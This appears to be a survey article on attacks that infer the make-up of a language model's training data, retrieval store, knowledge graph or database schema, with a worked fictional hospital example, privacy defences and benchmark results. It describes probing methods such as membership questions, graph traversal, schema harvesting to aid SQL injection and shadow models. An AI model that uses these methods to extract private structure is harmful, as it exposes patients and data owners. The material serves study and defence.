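# Inferring the Structure of a Language Model's Training or Retrieval Data as a Security Risk

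## The structure of a model's data and who can probe for it

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. Companies and public bodies adapt such models to their own work, often by training them further on private records or connecting them to private files. Users of the product see only its answers, but those answers sometimes reproduce passages of the private text. Recovering text in this way is called data extraction. Users can also learn about the structure of a dataset, which is its make-up rather than its wording. For example, they may learn what share of the records concerns a particular illness, which sources went into the training text, whether a particular document is in the files, or which columns the database has. They can often work out such facts without recovering a sentence of any record.

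Suppose a hospital runs an assistant for its doctors and a simpler version for its patients. The note a doctor typed after seeing one patient, Mrs Weber, is content. The fact that 4 per cent of the hospital's patients have HIV is structure, and so is the existence of a biopsy report on Mrs Weber, whatever the report contains. Structure also includes the columns of the patient table, one of which might record enrolment in a drug trial, and the links from patients to diagnoses and from diagnoses to drugs.

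This hospital is fictional, but a real one has tested a similar system. In *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) describe an assistant they installed in the records system of a European university hospital. It drew on structured patient data, clinical documents and medical literature. In a one-month pilot, 64 per cent of the 28 participating physicians used it daily.

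The line between structure and content is not sharp. Nobody can tell from the HIV share alone whether Mrs Weber has HIV. But a link from her name to an antiretroviral drug, although formally part of the structure, reveals about as much as the doctor's note would.

Learning individual records does not reveal the makeup of the whole dataset, or the reverse. Someone who has extracted fifty conversations from the assistant still does not know the HIV share, because extracted samples are typically biased, as *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) points out. Membership inference, which tests whether a given record is in the data, does not add up to an overall picture either, at least for a large corpus. *LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) argues that small errors on single records accumulate over millions of them. The tests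 also tend to work better on some kinds of text than on others, which skews the total.

### Where the data sit

The assistant depends on five data sources: a pretraining corpus, a fine-tuning set, a retrieval store, a knowledge graph and a connected database. These may have different owners. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, observes that different organisations often collect data, train models, deploy them and build applications. The hospital owns the last four sources, but it almost certainly did not assemble the pretraining corpus, and a leak about that corpus is the model developer's problem.

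Pretraining is the long first stage. By the account in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers gather text from across the internet, filter it and remove duplicates, then train on it for weeks or months with tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. At each point in a document the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, it lowers the loss

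L = −Σ log f(tᵢ | t₀, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where f is the probability that the model gave to token tᵢ after the tokens before it.

To produce text, the software runs the same prediction forward. It draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. What comes out is therefore a sample from a distribution that training fitted to the corpus. If a tenth of the corpus was computer code, a model that starts from an almost empty prompt will produce code some of the time, and very roughly in that proportion. Luo and colleagues write the corpus as a weighted sum,

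p(x) = α₁p₁(x) + … + α_K p_K(x),

where pᵢ(x) is the probability of the text x within domain i (Wikipedia, say, or code) and αᵢ is that domain's share. The shares are the data mixture. The model's own output follows a similar sum with shares πᵢ, and these can drift away from αᵢ because the model fitted some domains poorly, because of the sampling settings, or because the prompt or later training pushed it towards a certain style. Anyone who counts outputs measures π and has to hope that it lies close to α.

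Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a much smaller dataset chosen for one job. The hospital takes a ready-made model and trains it on several thousand past conversations between patients and doctors. Huang and colleagues distinguish two common methods. Supervised fine-tuning computes the loss only on the doctor's reply and uses the patient's message as context, while causal language-modelling fine-tuning computes the loss on every token, including those in the patient's message.

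Whether a model is trained on whole conversations or only on the replies affects what an outsider can find out. A patient's sex usually comes out in the patient's own message, sometimes only by implication, as when she mentions her gynaecologist. A model trained on whole conversations can generate new patients' messages, with women in them about as often as in the training set. A model trained only on the replies has less exposure to that ratio, and Huang and colleagues got much worse estimates of it from simple sampling. A diagnosis tends to appear in both the patient's message and the reply, so either kind of training can preserve its frequency. Estimating such a share from a model's behaviour is called property inference. An outsider would use it to estimate the HIV figure by having the model generate many consultations and counting those that involve HIV.

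Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, lets a model answer from the hospital's data without having learned it. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) describes how software first converts every document in the store into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near one another. When a doctor types a question, the software converts that too, finds the few documents whose embeddings are closest, and adds their text to the model's input alongside the question. Besides plain text, *Securing Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists databases, graphs, images and the saved memory of AI agents as sources that such systems search.

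A retrieval system's answer depends on what its search fetches, and the search can fetch only documents in the store. If a hospital's store contains Mrs Weber's biopsy report, a question about a detail in it gets a specific and correct answer; otherwise the answer is vague or wrong. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) turns this into a test, using natural-sounding questions that the system can answer accurately only if it has the target document. The tester must already know the document, because the questions come from its text, so the test reveals only that the store contains it. That fact can itself be sensitive, as with a report from an oncology ward or a leaked memo whose recipient was supposed to be secret.

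Ordinary RAG works well when a single passage can answer the question, but poorly when the question is about a whole collection. Liu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give this as the reason for Graph RAG, which stores data as a knowledge graph. The graph's nodes are entities (patients, diseases, drugs), and its edges are typed relations between them ("diagnosed with", "treated with"). The software selects the entities whose descriptions are closest to the question, collects the relations around them, adds related text passages, and passes everything to the model. In some systems, the model instead moves through the graph step by step, choosing where to go next.

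In graph RAG, the answer to a question about one entity tends to name its neighbours. *GraphSteal* (Gu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) treats each answer as one step across the hidden graph and uses every neighbour as the subject of a further question. The paper gives the example of a chain from person to diagnosis to treatment. The widely used versions of graph RAG also attach a written description to each entity and relation, which blurs the line between structure and content a little more. Liu and colleagues found that such systems leaked less of the original text than ordinary RAG did, but more of the entities and relations.

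A model connected to a database translates plain-English questions into SQL, the language used to query databases. When a doctor asks for the average age of patients on warfarin, the model receives the question along with the schema, which lists the database's tables, columns, data types and keys. It then writes a query, which must name the tables and columns it uses. Klisura and Rios (2024), in *Unmasking Database Vulnerabilities*, note that many products show this query to the user, so that an analyst can check it or learn from it. They add that supplying the whole schema with each question can improve accuracy but also makes more of the schema accessible to users.

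Training data leave only statistical traces in a model's weights, so a prober working from those traces can only estimate the data's structure. Retrieval stores and databases sit outside the model, and a prober can get a few of their items with each query. Listing those items step by step is called structural enumeration. Staff can also add a report to a store without retraining the model, so a prober who returns a month later may find out what has changed.

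### Who might probe, and what they can see

A competitor is the most obvious party to probe for the structure of a model's data. Huang and colleagues give the example of a customer-service model from which a rival could learn that a company serves mainly low-income customers. Knowledge graphs are a target for a different reason. Liu and colleagues point out that they have substantial commercial value and often rest on proprietary data that experts have annotated.

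Klisura and Rios worry more about insiders. Their typical adversary may be an employee who is allowed to ask the assistant questions but not to see how the database is organised. A list of the database's tables can expose internal projects. It also helps with SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into an ordinary input, because the attacker knows which table names to use.

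An ordinary customer can ask a membership question without planning an attack. For example, a patient with a login who asks the model whether a neighbour has been to the clinic is asking whether that neighbour's records are in its data.

Auditors also use many of the same techniques, for reasons that most people would applaud. Public knowledge of how most advanced models are developed is limited, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Luo and colleagues built their method for people who want to check a model for demographic bias or copyright risk when its developer will not disclose the training mixture. This complicates defence, because a measure that hides the make-up of the data from a competitor will probably also hide it from an outside auditor, unless the owner gives the auditor separate access.

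How much someone can infer about a model's data depends on their access. With black-box access, they can only send queries and read the answers, though NIST notes that some services also return token probabilities or let the user change the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. An attacker with grey-box access also has background knowledge. In the version that Huang and colleagues use, the attacker knows which base model the hospital started from, how it ran the fine-tuning and how many records it used, and also has a set of similar conversations. The attacker can use these to train shadow models, which are copies trained on data with a chosen share of HIV-related records, and measure how the frequencies of certain words change with that share. The attacker then estimates the share in the hospital's data by finding the value that best fits the word frequencies of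 the hospital's model.

Writers do not agree on the boundaries. NIST uses "gray-box" for anything between almost no knowledge and full knowledge. Arzanipour and colleagues separate what an attacker can access from what the attacker already knows, so an attacker is either an outsider or an insider, and either informed about the data or not. These four types fit the hospital better than a single scale does, because motive and access do not always correspond. An insider may have only the chat window, as a rival hospital does, but the rival also has thousands of patient conversations of its own. If the first hospital has announced which open model it built on, the rival is close to grey-box access. It still falls short because the grey-box setting of Huang and colleagues assumes that the attacker's data differ from the target's only in the share the attacker is trying to infer, and two real hospitals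 will also differ in their patients' ages, languages and much else.

Attackers with more than query access can use other methods. *WARP* (2026) recovers the mixture of domains in a fine-tuning set from the model's weights alone, so publishing the weights can expose that mixture. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes a method that needs only the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and a few samples from each candidate source. The method applies to tokenizers built by merging pairs of symbols one after another, in an order that depends on the tokenizer's training text. Each merge therefore constrains the possible mixtures, and a linear program finds the mixture that best fits the constraints.

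The table sets out the main kinds of structure, with harms drawn from the hospital and from the developer of the model it uses.

| Kind of structure | Usual way of inferring it | Example of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of records with an attribute | Sample many outputs and count, or compare the model with shadow models | Word spreads that the hospital treats many people with HIV, and stigma keeps patients away |
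| Data mixture of a pretraining corpus | Sort generated text by domain and correct for sorting errors, or work back from the tokenizer | A rival developer starts from the recovered recipe and skips much of the search for a good one |
| Documents held in a retrieval store | Ask questions that only the document in question can answer | An outsider confirms that the hospital has a biopsy report on Mrs Weber |
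| Links in a knowledge graph | Ask about one entity, then about each neighbour that the answer names | A link from a patient to a drug exposes a diagnosis she has kept private |
| Schema of a connected database | Collect the table and column names that appear in generated SQL | A column for trial enrolment reveals an unannounced drug trial, and the names help an attacker aim an SQL injection |

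## When learning the structure counts as a breach

The harms in the table are not equally convincing. A stranger who reads the doctor's note on Mrs Weber has plainly breached her privacy. If he learns only that 4 per cent of the hospital's patients have HIV, it is less clear whom he has wronged. Four main arguments support taking the second case as seriously as the first, and each holds only under certain conditions.

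### Four arguments for protecting structure

The simplest argument is that the structure may itself be secret. Lebanon has not held a national census since 1932, when the count revealed the religious make-up of the population. Chen and Ohrimenko (2022), in *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms*, use this make-up as an example of information that is politically explosive even if no individual's religion is revealed. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, give the commercial example of a spam filter trained on a company's emails. If an outsider can tell from the filter, near the end of a financial quarter, that 80 per cent of those emails were negative in tone when 50 per cent would be normal, they have a hint that the company's results will be bad.

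Much structure is harmless or already public, though. In ChatDoctor, a widely used set of conversations between patients and doctors, Huang and colleagues could identify the patient's sex in 29,791 cases, and 64 per cent of those patients were women. That figure seems unlikely to hurt anyone. Outsiders may already be able to estimate even the HIV share if the health authority publishes a regional rate. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) counts a global property as confidential when it relates to proprietary information that the owner is unwilling to share. This definition depends on the owner's preferences, and some owners are unwilling to share even harmless information. A better test is how much querying the model improves an outsider's guess.

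In other cases, the existence of a record is enough to reveal the secret. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), mentions a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where learning that someone is in the data reveals that they have the disease. Arzanipour and colleagues describe a financial example, in which someone probes a model to check whether its store contains a particular firm's confidential audit reports. How much a record's existence reveals depends on how the owner chose the records. A person's presence in a general hospital's files reveals only that they have been to hospital at some point, as most people have. Learning that a public web page is in a pretraining corpus usually reveals nothing about its author beyond what is already on the page.

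The third argument treats structure as an asset that a rival can copy. Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013) introduced property inference in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*, and privacy was not their concern. They imagined a speech recogniser that outperforms its competitors even though they all use the same published algorithms. Its training recordings are of ordinary words, so they contain nothing private. A rival who learned the mix of voices, such as how many speakers were women or had Indian accents, could assemble a similar training set without infringing any intellectual property right.

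In that example the structure is worth more than the content. But a rival who learns the mix of accents still has to find and record the speakers, so the leak saves little if that is the expensive part. The argument is stronger for a knowledge graph that experts have annotated link by link, because the links are most of the product.

Knowing how the data is structured can make it easier to steal records later. Table names help an attacker write an SQL injection. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers can use membership inference to extract data, by having the model generate many passages and keeping the ones that the membership test marks as training data. Suri and Evans add that knowing the statistics of a training set can improve membership inference. This matters only if the attacker can reach the records. If a database checks each user's permissions on every row, someone who knows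 all the table names still cannot read rows they lack permission to see.

A general objection to the whole project is also that no useful model can hide every property of its data. Learning consists of absorbing regularities, and Suri and Evans concede that property inference is difficult to distinguish from the normal purpose of machine learning. Huang and colleagues reply that the properties owners worry about are often unrelated to the model's task. The hospital's assistant needs to give correct answers about how HIV drugs interact with other medicines, and it can do so whether 4 or 14 per cent of its training conversations concerned HIV. The reply works for most tasks, but a model that suggests diagnoses does better if it has learned how common each disease is among the patients it will be used for.

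### Inference as a guessing game

Researchers borrow games from cryptography to measure how much a model leaks. Ateniese and colleagues trained shadow models on data with and without a certain property, then trained another classifier to tell the two groups of models apart. They did not attempt a formal definition, but Suri and Evans later turned this approach into a game with exact rules.

The game starts from a public distribution of data, D, and two ways of altering it, G₀ and G₁. For the hospital, G₀(D) might be patient conversations of which 30 per cent come from women, and G₁(D) the same with 50 per cent. A trainer flips a coin to choose b, which is 0 or 1, draws a dataset from G_b(D), trains a model on it and gives the attacker access to the model. The attacker then makes a guess, g, about the coin. The attacker's advantage is

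Adv = | Pr[g = 1 | b = 1] − Pr[g = 1 | b = 0] |,

which is 0 for someone who guesses at random and 1 for someone who is always right. An attacker who is right three times out of four under either distribution has an advantage of 0.5.

The attacker has to supply the two hypotheses, and in practice nobody knows beforehand that the share is either 30 or 50 per cent. Huang and colleagues therefore define the task as estimating a ratio,

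r = (1/n) · Σ P(xᵢ, yᵢ),

where n is the number of conversations, xᵢ is the patient's message, yᵢ is the doctor's reply, and P equals 1 if the conversation has the property and 0 if it does not. An attacker who can always estimate r to within less than 10 percentage points will always win the game between 30 and 50, so estimation is the more demanding task. It also complicates defence. An attacker can estimate r by counting outputs or from word frequencies, and Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, see no reason to expect one defence to push every such estimate to the same false value.

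r describes the dataset, while G₀ and G₁ describe the population it was drawn from. *Attribute Privacy* (2020) defines privacy separately for each, since an owner may want to hide the make-up of a sample but not that of the population. The distinction rarely matters for large datasets. If an owner draws 6,500 conversations at random from a population in which 30 per cent come from women, r will usually be within about one point of 30 per cent. In a trial with forty patients drawn from a population that is 30 per cent women, r could easily be 20 or 40 per cent.

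*SoK* (2022) puts property inference and membership inference into one family of games and includes a case between the two. In that case, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's data was used in training, without having any of the records that person contributed. For example, the attacker might know how Mrs Weber writes but never have seen her messages to the hospital.

For retrieval systems, Arzanipour and colleagues define a game about a single document. A challenger flips a coin to decide whether to pick a document d* from inside or outside the store. The attacker sends a question, receives the system's answer along with d*, and has to decide whether d* was in the store. The store has document-level membership privacy if no efficient attacker can beat a 50 per cent success rate by more than a negligible amount. The attacker here chooses the question before seeing d*,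 but the membership tests described earlier take their questions from the document's text, so a system could meet this definition and still be vulnerable to those tests.

An attacker can also win any of these games and learn only that a hospital treats more women than men. The games measure leakage, so people must decide separately whether the leaked fact deserved protection.

### Why protecting each record leaves proportions exposed

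Differential privacy is the standard guarantee for individual records. A randomised procedure M, such as a training run or the publication of a statistic, satisfies it if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs. A small ε means that no single record has much influence on what comes out, and δ allows for a small probability of failure.

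Suri and Evans point out that most differentially private methods aim to make totals as accurate as possible while protecting individuals. Suppose a hospital with 6,500 patients wants to publish how many are women, with ε = 1. The usual method adds random noise, which at this setting changes the count by one patient on average. Readers can't tell with confidence whether the count includes a particular woman, but they still learn the share of women to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

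Much the same happens when the noise goes into the records themselves. Wang, Lin and Fanti (2026) explain in *QuanText* that the noise typically averages zero, so it largely cancels out over many records. For example, the hospital could flip the recorded sex in each file with a probability of one in four (an ε of about 1.1). If 30 per cent of the patients are women, about 40 per cent of all the files will be marked female afterwards. Anyone who knows the flipping rate can work back from 40 to 30, with a typical error of just over one percentage point. Wang and colleagues tested two differentially private ways of generating synthetic text, and both left the proportions exposed at every ε from 1 to 4.

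The formal guarantee weakens in the same way when two datasets differ in k records, because the bound applies once for each record and exp(ε) becomes exp(kε). Suppose the hospital fine-tunes its assistant on 6,500 conversations and wants to hide whether 30 or 50 per cent of them come from women. Those shares correspond to 1,950 and 3,250 conversations, so turning one dataset into the other means changing 1,300 records, and a guarantee of ε per record weakens to 1,300ε. With ε = 1, some output could be more likely under one dataset than under the other by a factor of exp(1,300), a number with 565 digits.

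A bound that loose is only a worst case and does not prove that the share leaks, but there is also experimental evidence. Ateniese and colleagues, who called differential privacy "utterly insecure in our model", applied it to an algorithm that clusters network traffic. The cluster positions still showed whether the web traffic in the training data had gone to Google. This was an easy case, because either all of the web traffic had gone there or none had. Vassilev and colleagues cite further negative results from other groups.

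To hide the share of women, the hospital would need a far smaller ε. With δ = 0, an attacker who starts out thinking the two datasets equally likely can be right with a probability of at most

exp(1,300ε) / (1 + exp(1,300ε)).

Keeping this to 73 per cent requires an ε of 1/1,300, or about 0.0008, and keeping it to 55 per cent requires about 0.00015. The United States Census Bureau used an ε of 19.61 for its 2020 release, according to Vassilev and colleagues, who note that large values are common in practice because small ones reduce accuracy too much.

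At ε = 1/1,300, the noise on a published count averages 1,300 patients, which hides the number of women along with everything else. If 500 patients are allergic to penicillin, the published figure could easily be 1,800 or minus 800. The effect on a trained model is just as bad. The whole dataset is only five times 1,300 records, so at the stricter setting even replacing every conversation can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 2.7. If a model fine-tuned on a car dealer's emails had a 1 per cent chance of passing some medical test, the same model fine-tuned on the hospital's conversations would have at most a 2.7 per cent chance, so it would have learned almost nothing from them.

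*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) considers the extreme case of a guarantee that nobody can tell which of two candidate records went into training. It argues that a classifier with that guarantee could not distinguish a cat from a dog. The group calculation suggests why. If swapping any one picture has a negligible effect on the model, then so does swapping all of them, labels included.

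This rules out keeping all training data confidential, but an owner could still protect selected facts. Villa and colleagues conclude that someone must first identify the confidential data, which is itself a difficult classification problem. Removing the sensitive records may not be enough. Wang and colleagues warn that if a hospital deletes every record that mentions diabetes, an attacker may still infer the number of deleted records from related attributes such as age.

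Differential privacy looks better suited to hiding whether one document is in the store, because that is a fact about one record. Arzanipour and colleagues define a differentially private retriever as one whose results for any question have nearly the same distribution whether or not a given document is in the store. They propose adding random noise to each document's relevance score and fetching the documents with the highest noisy scores. They conclude that an attacker's chance of answering "in the store" differs between the two cases by at most δ. That bound omits ε, but with ε = 1 and δ = 0, the guarantee allows a difference of up to 0.46.

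The definition also requires that a retriever almost never fetch any particular document, however relevant. The probability of fetching d* is zero when it is not in the store, so the inequality caps the probability at δ when it is. Adding noise to the scores cannot change that. A workable guarantee would probably have to cover the final answer instead, with each answer drawing on enough documents that no single one matters much.

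### Guarantees for whole distributions

Since the trouble comes from protecting records one at a time, an obvious alternative is to protect the proportion directly. In distribution privacy, the owner lists pairs of distributions that an outsider should not be able to tell apart, such as "30 per cent women" and "50 per cent women". For every such pair θᵢ and θⱼ, in either order, the procedure M has to satisfy

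Pr[M(Data) ∈ S | θᵢ] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(Data) ∈ S | θⱼ] + δ.

The inequality looks like the one for differential privacy, but the dataset is also random, drawn from θᵢ or θⱼ. Chen and Ohrimenko took this definition from earlier work on location data and applied it to entire datasets.

Their main method calculates how far the published figures would shift, on average, between the two distributions, and adds noise in proportion to that shift. Only the figures affected by the share of women need noise. Natural variation in the data also provides protection. If customers' incomes vary so much that the average reveals little about the share of women, a company may be able to publish the average almost unchanged.

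Chen and Ohrimenko tested this on records from the 1994 American census. They published five statistics about groups of 100 people, including average age and weekly working hours, and tried to hide whether 45 or 55 per cent of a group earned more than $50,000. They measured error as the distance between the true and published figures. At ε = 1, the error was about 35 for the basic method, 13 for the best variant, and 1,540 for differential privacy extended to the whole group. In a separate test, the new methods reduced an attacker's accuracy from 75 per cent to close to 50 per cent.

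The attacker did no better than chance at ε = 0.1, but the errors of 35 and 13 were at ε = 1. At ε = 0.2 the errors had already grown to 177 and 70, and they keep growing as ε shrinks. None of the five statistics can be much above 100, so they were probably close to useless at ε = 0.1. Distribution privacy sacrifices far less accuracy than the group version of differential privacy, but in this test it still sacrificed a lot.

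The bigger obstacle in a working system is that somebody has to write down the candidate distributions. Chen and Ohrimenko assume that a domain expert can do this, but admit that the modelling may be difficult in practice. They could use a bell curve for five averages, but nobody has a comparable description of everything a language model might write after fine-tuning on data with 30 per cent women rather than 50. The guarantee also covers only the listed pairs, so a hospital that lists sex and HIV status has no guarantee about age. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) adds that attribute privacy, a closely related framework, does not directly yield a usable limit on an attacker's accuracy.

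Wang and colleagues use a newer measure, Statistic Maximal Leakage, that does bound an attacker's chance of success. It is the logarithm of the largest ratio, over all attacks and prior beliefs, between the attacker's chance of guessing the secret after seeing the released data and the best chance beforehand. If the leakage is at most η, an attacker whose chance was α beforehand has a chance of at most α · exp(η) afterward. This comes close to the test proposed above for harmless or public structure, because it measures only how much the release improves the attacker's chance.

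Wang and colleagues' QuanText method randomly picks a distribution close to the real one and has a language model rewrite each record to match it. The proof assumes that the model rewrites exactly as instructed and requires a limit on how much writing style reveals about content. Wang and colleagues do not know how to estimate that limit in practice.

Even if both assumptions hold, the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of attributes grows. For the tweets, which are labelled by topic, stance and sentiment, the formula lets the attacker's chance of success grow 2,048-fold at the strictest setting tested, so it gives no protection against an attacker who already had a 1 in 2,000 chance of guessing the share. With a single attribute, the chance can at most double, which is a meaningful limit.

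### What the official taxonomies cover

Engineers deciding which attacks to test for often start from a published list, and the two best-known lists cover structure inference unevenly. Vassilev and colleagues define property inference and list it as NISTAML.034 in the predictive AI part of their index, which covers systems such as classifiers. The generative AI part includes membership inference, data extraction and the compromise of connected resources, but not property inference. This looks more like a lag than a judgement that language models are immune, since they say that many attacks on predictive systems also apply to generative ones. The index may also change, because the report's publication page has carried a notice since June 2025 of an unspecified error on the page where the index begins.

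The other list comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks software security risks. It published a new top ten for language model applications on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The ten categories given in SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* do not include property inference or membership inference by name. The closest are sensitive information disclosure, ranked second, and two lower-ranked categories, "hidden context exposure" and "vector and embedding weaknesses".

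Hidden context exposure is the category that has moved furthest towards covering structure. The security company Invicti describes it as an expansion of the 2025 entry on leaked system prompts, which are the operator's standing instructions to a model. SecureFlag, another security company, says it now also covers text fetched from a knowledge base and the schemas of the tools a model can call, even when an attacker only infers them. The category would probably also cover an attacker piecing together a database schema from a model's answers.

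The hospital's HIV share fits less well. SecureFlag explains that an exposure matters for security when the hidden context contains secrets or reveals details that materially increase what an attacker can do, which covers structural details that lead to further attacks. But the HIV share is a fact about the training data, not something in the model's context, and an outsider who learns it may not be planning a further attack. A team working through the OWASP list category by category could easily test for a leaked schema and never check whether the model reveals the make-up of its training set.

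## Estimating the share of sensitive records in fine-tuning data

Researchers inferred the make-up of training data from other kinds of model for years before anyone tried it on a large language model. In one experiment, Ateniese and colleagues used 11,137 recordings from a public collection to train some speech recognisers only on speakers with Indian accents and others only on speakers without. They then gave the recognisers' internal parameters to a decision tree, which classified 91 per cent of the test items correctly, and 97 per cent when it considered only the five speech sounds that differed most. The method required full access to the recogniser, and it only distinguished training data made up entirely of Indian-accented speakers from data with none, which is much easier than distinguishing a 30 per cent share from a 50 per cent share.

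*Property Inference from Poisoning* (2021) describes an early attack on a text model, a spam filter trained on emails from the energy company Enron. The attacker can estimate what fraction of the training emails were negative in tone by seeing only whether the filter labels emails as spam, but must first add some emails to the training set.

Suri and Evans proposed a unit for comparing such attacks. If an attack estimates a share α with squared error ω, it is worth as much as reading

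n = α(1 − α) / ω

records drawn at random from the training distribution. They trained hundreds of models on data with known shares, then used the weights of those models to learn how to read the share from a target's weights. For the share of women, this was worth about 9 records against a classifier that predicts income and about 11 against one that detects smiles. Against a model that estimates age from X-rays of hands, it was worth about 269.

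Models that generate data are easier targets because their output resembles the training data. In *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator. They generated many faces, used a separate classifier to label each one male or female, and used the share labeled male as their estimate. On a collection of celebrity photographs, their estimate of the share of men was off by 2.4 percentage points on average. For the share of young people in another collection, the error was 9.7 points.

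### The PropInfer experiments

Huang and colleagues adapted this method to language models and built a benchmark, PropInfer, to test it. Its records come from ChatDoctor, the patient–doctor conversations mentioned earlier. The researchers selected conversations containing words such as "daughter" or "pregnant", had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the patient's sex, and dropped the unclear cases. They checked 100 labels by hand and agreed with all of them.

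The researchers reserved 14,791 of the labelled conversations for a grey-box attacker. They drew training sets of 6,500 conversations from the other 15,000, making women 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the patients, with three random draws at each share. Because they set the share, they could check whether an estimate rose and fell with the true value.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on these sets: Llama-1 and Llama-3 from Meta, and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. Each has roughly 7 or 8 billion weights. Llama-1 and Pythia came out before ChatDoctor, so it cannot have been in their pretraining data, but it may have been in Llama-3's. They trained each model in two ways, computing the loss either on the doctor's answer only or on the whole dialogue. Both times they used LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added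 ones.

A second group of experiments estimated the shares of different diagnoses in a training set of 50,000 conversations. The set kept their natural frequencies, with 5.1 per cent about mental disorders, 12.7 per cent about digestive disorders and 10.6 per cent about childbirth, a category that includes pregnancy and infertility. This is a weaker test because each diagnosis has only one true share, so the experiments can't show whether the estimate would change if that share were different.

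### Sampling, labelling and averaging

The generation attack needs only black-box access. The attacker writes a short opening to a patient's message, with no hint of who the patient is, and the model completes it. Huang and colleagues generated 2,000 texts from each of three openings and had GPT-4o label each text as female, male or unclear. They discarded the unclear texts, calculated the share labelled female for each opening and averaged the three shares.

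A few hundred texts are enough for a rough answer, for the same reason that a small opinion poll can describe a large country. If the generated patients are independent draws and a proportion r of them are women, an estimate from n texts has a standard error of

√( r(1 − r) / n ).

For a share of 30 per cent, the formula gives an error of about 2 percentage points with 500 texts and 1 point with 2,000. This error does not depend on the size of the training set. The measurements agree with the formula, since the average error for Llama-3 trained on whole dialogues fell below 2 points with 500 texts.

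Rare properties are harder to estimate. For the fictional hospital's HIV share of 4 per cent, 500 texts give a standard error of 0.9 points, so an estimate of 2.5 or 5.5 per cent would not be unusual. Texts that don't mention HIV status are also left out of the count if the attacker treats them as unclear.

Sampling more output from the model reduces only the random error in the estimate. It does not correct for any difference between the mix of records in the output and the mix in the training data.

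### Shadow models and word frequencies

The second attack, which needs grey-box access, tries to correct for that difference. Huang and colleagues trained five or six shadow models for each of seven shares of women in the data, from 20 to 80 per cent. They generated about 100,000 texts per opening from each shadow model and recorded what fraction of them contained each word.

A statistical filter then kept the words whose frequency correlated most strongly with the share of women. For Llama-1 trained on whole dialogues, these included "female", with a correlation of 0.96, and "his", with −0.96. A regression model built from many small decision trees learned to predict that share from the word frequencies. The attacker then measured the frequencies of the same words in the target's output and used the regression model to estimate the share.

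This approach takes far more computing time than counting. Each shadow model took 1.5 to 3 hours to train on two graphics cards, so training a full set takes 50 to 130 hours, before generating any text.

Huang and colleagues also tried two simpler methods. In the first, they asked the model what share of its training patients were women. The answers were around 50% regardless of the true share, so this worked about as well as guessing. The second method also used shadow models, but replaced word frequencies with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a given text. On average, it did worse than word frequencies for every base model and both kinds of training.

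### Why whole dialogues leak

The table gives the average error in percentage points at true shares of 30, 50 and 70 per cent. The last row shows the errors from ignoring the model and always answering 50 per cent.

| Base model | Loss computed on | Generation attack (30 / 50 / 70) | Word-frequency attack (30 / 50 / 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | whole dialogue | 1.7 / 2.6 / 3.3 | 3.4 / 0.0 / 6.6 |
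| Pythia | whole dialogue | 3.6 / 5.6 / 2.2 | 3.3 / 3.3 / 6.7 |
| Llama-3 | whole dialogue | 0.6 / 1.3 / 1.3 | 2.5 / 3.3 / 5.8 |
| Llama-1 | answers only | 36.5 / 15.5 / 1.5 | 11.4 / 7.3 / 6.9 |
| Pythia | answers only | 46.8 / 23.5 / 10.3 | 22.0 / 8.0 / 9.3 |
| Llama-3 | answers only | 23.6 / 5.8 / 14.0 | 8.3 / 7.3 / 10.7 |
| None (always 50 per cent) | – | 20 / 0 / 20 | 20 / 0 / 20 |

When the model is trained on whole dialogues, simple counting estimates the share very accurately. In Suri and Evans's unit, an error of 1.7 percentage points at a share of 30 per cent is equivalent to reading about 700 of the 6,500 records. This figure is somewhat too high, because the formula calls for squared errors and the table gives average absolute errors, but it is still far more than the 9 or 11 records for the income and smile classifiers.

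Whole dialogues leak more because the loss covers the patient's message, x, where the patient's sex usually shows, as well as the doctor's reply, y. The probability of a dialogue splits into two parts,

log P(x, y) = log P(x) + log P(y | x),

and whole-dialogue training raises both, so a wrong ratio of women to men in P(x) raises the loss. Answers-only training raises just the second part, and nothing in it corrects the model for inventing too many women.

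The very small errors in the table may slightly overstate the attack's accuracy. In a separate run on Llama-3 trained on whole dialogues, the average estimates were 35.5, 51.6 and 69.6 per cent. These clearly track the true shares, but the error at 30 per cent is 5.5 points, compared with 0.6 in the table. Some variation is likely because each figure in the table averages only three models.

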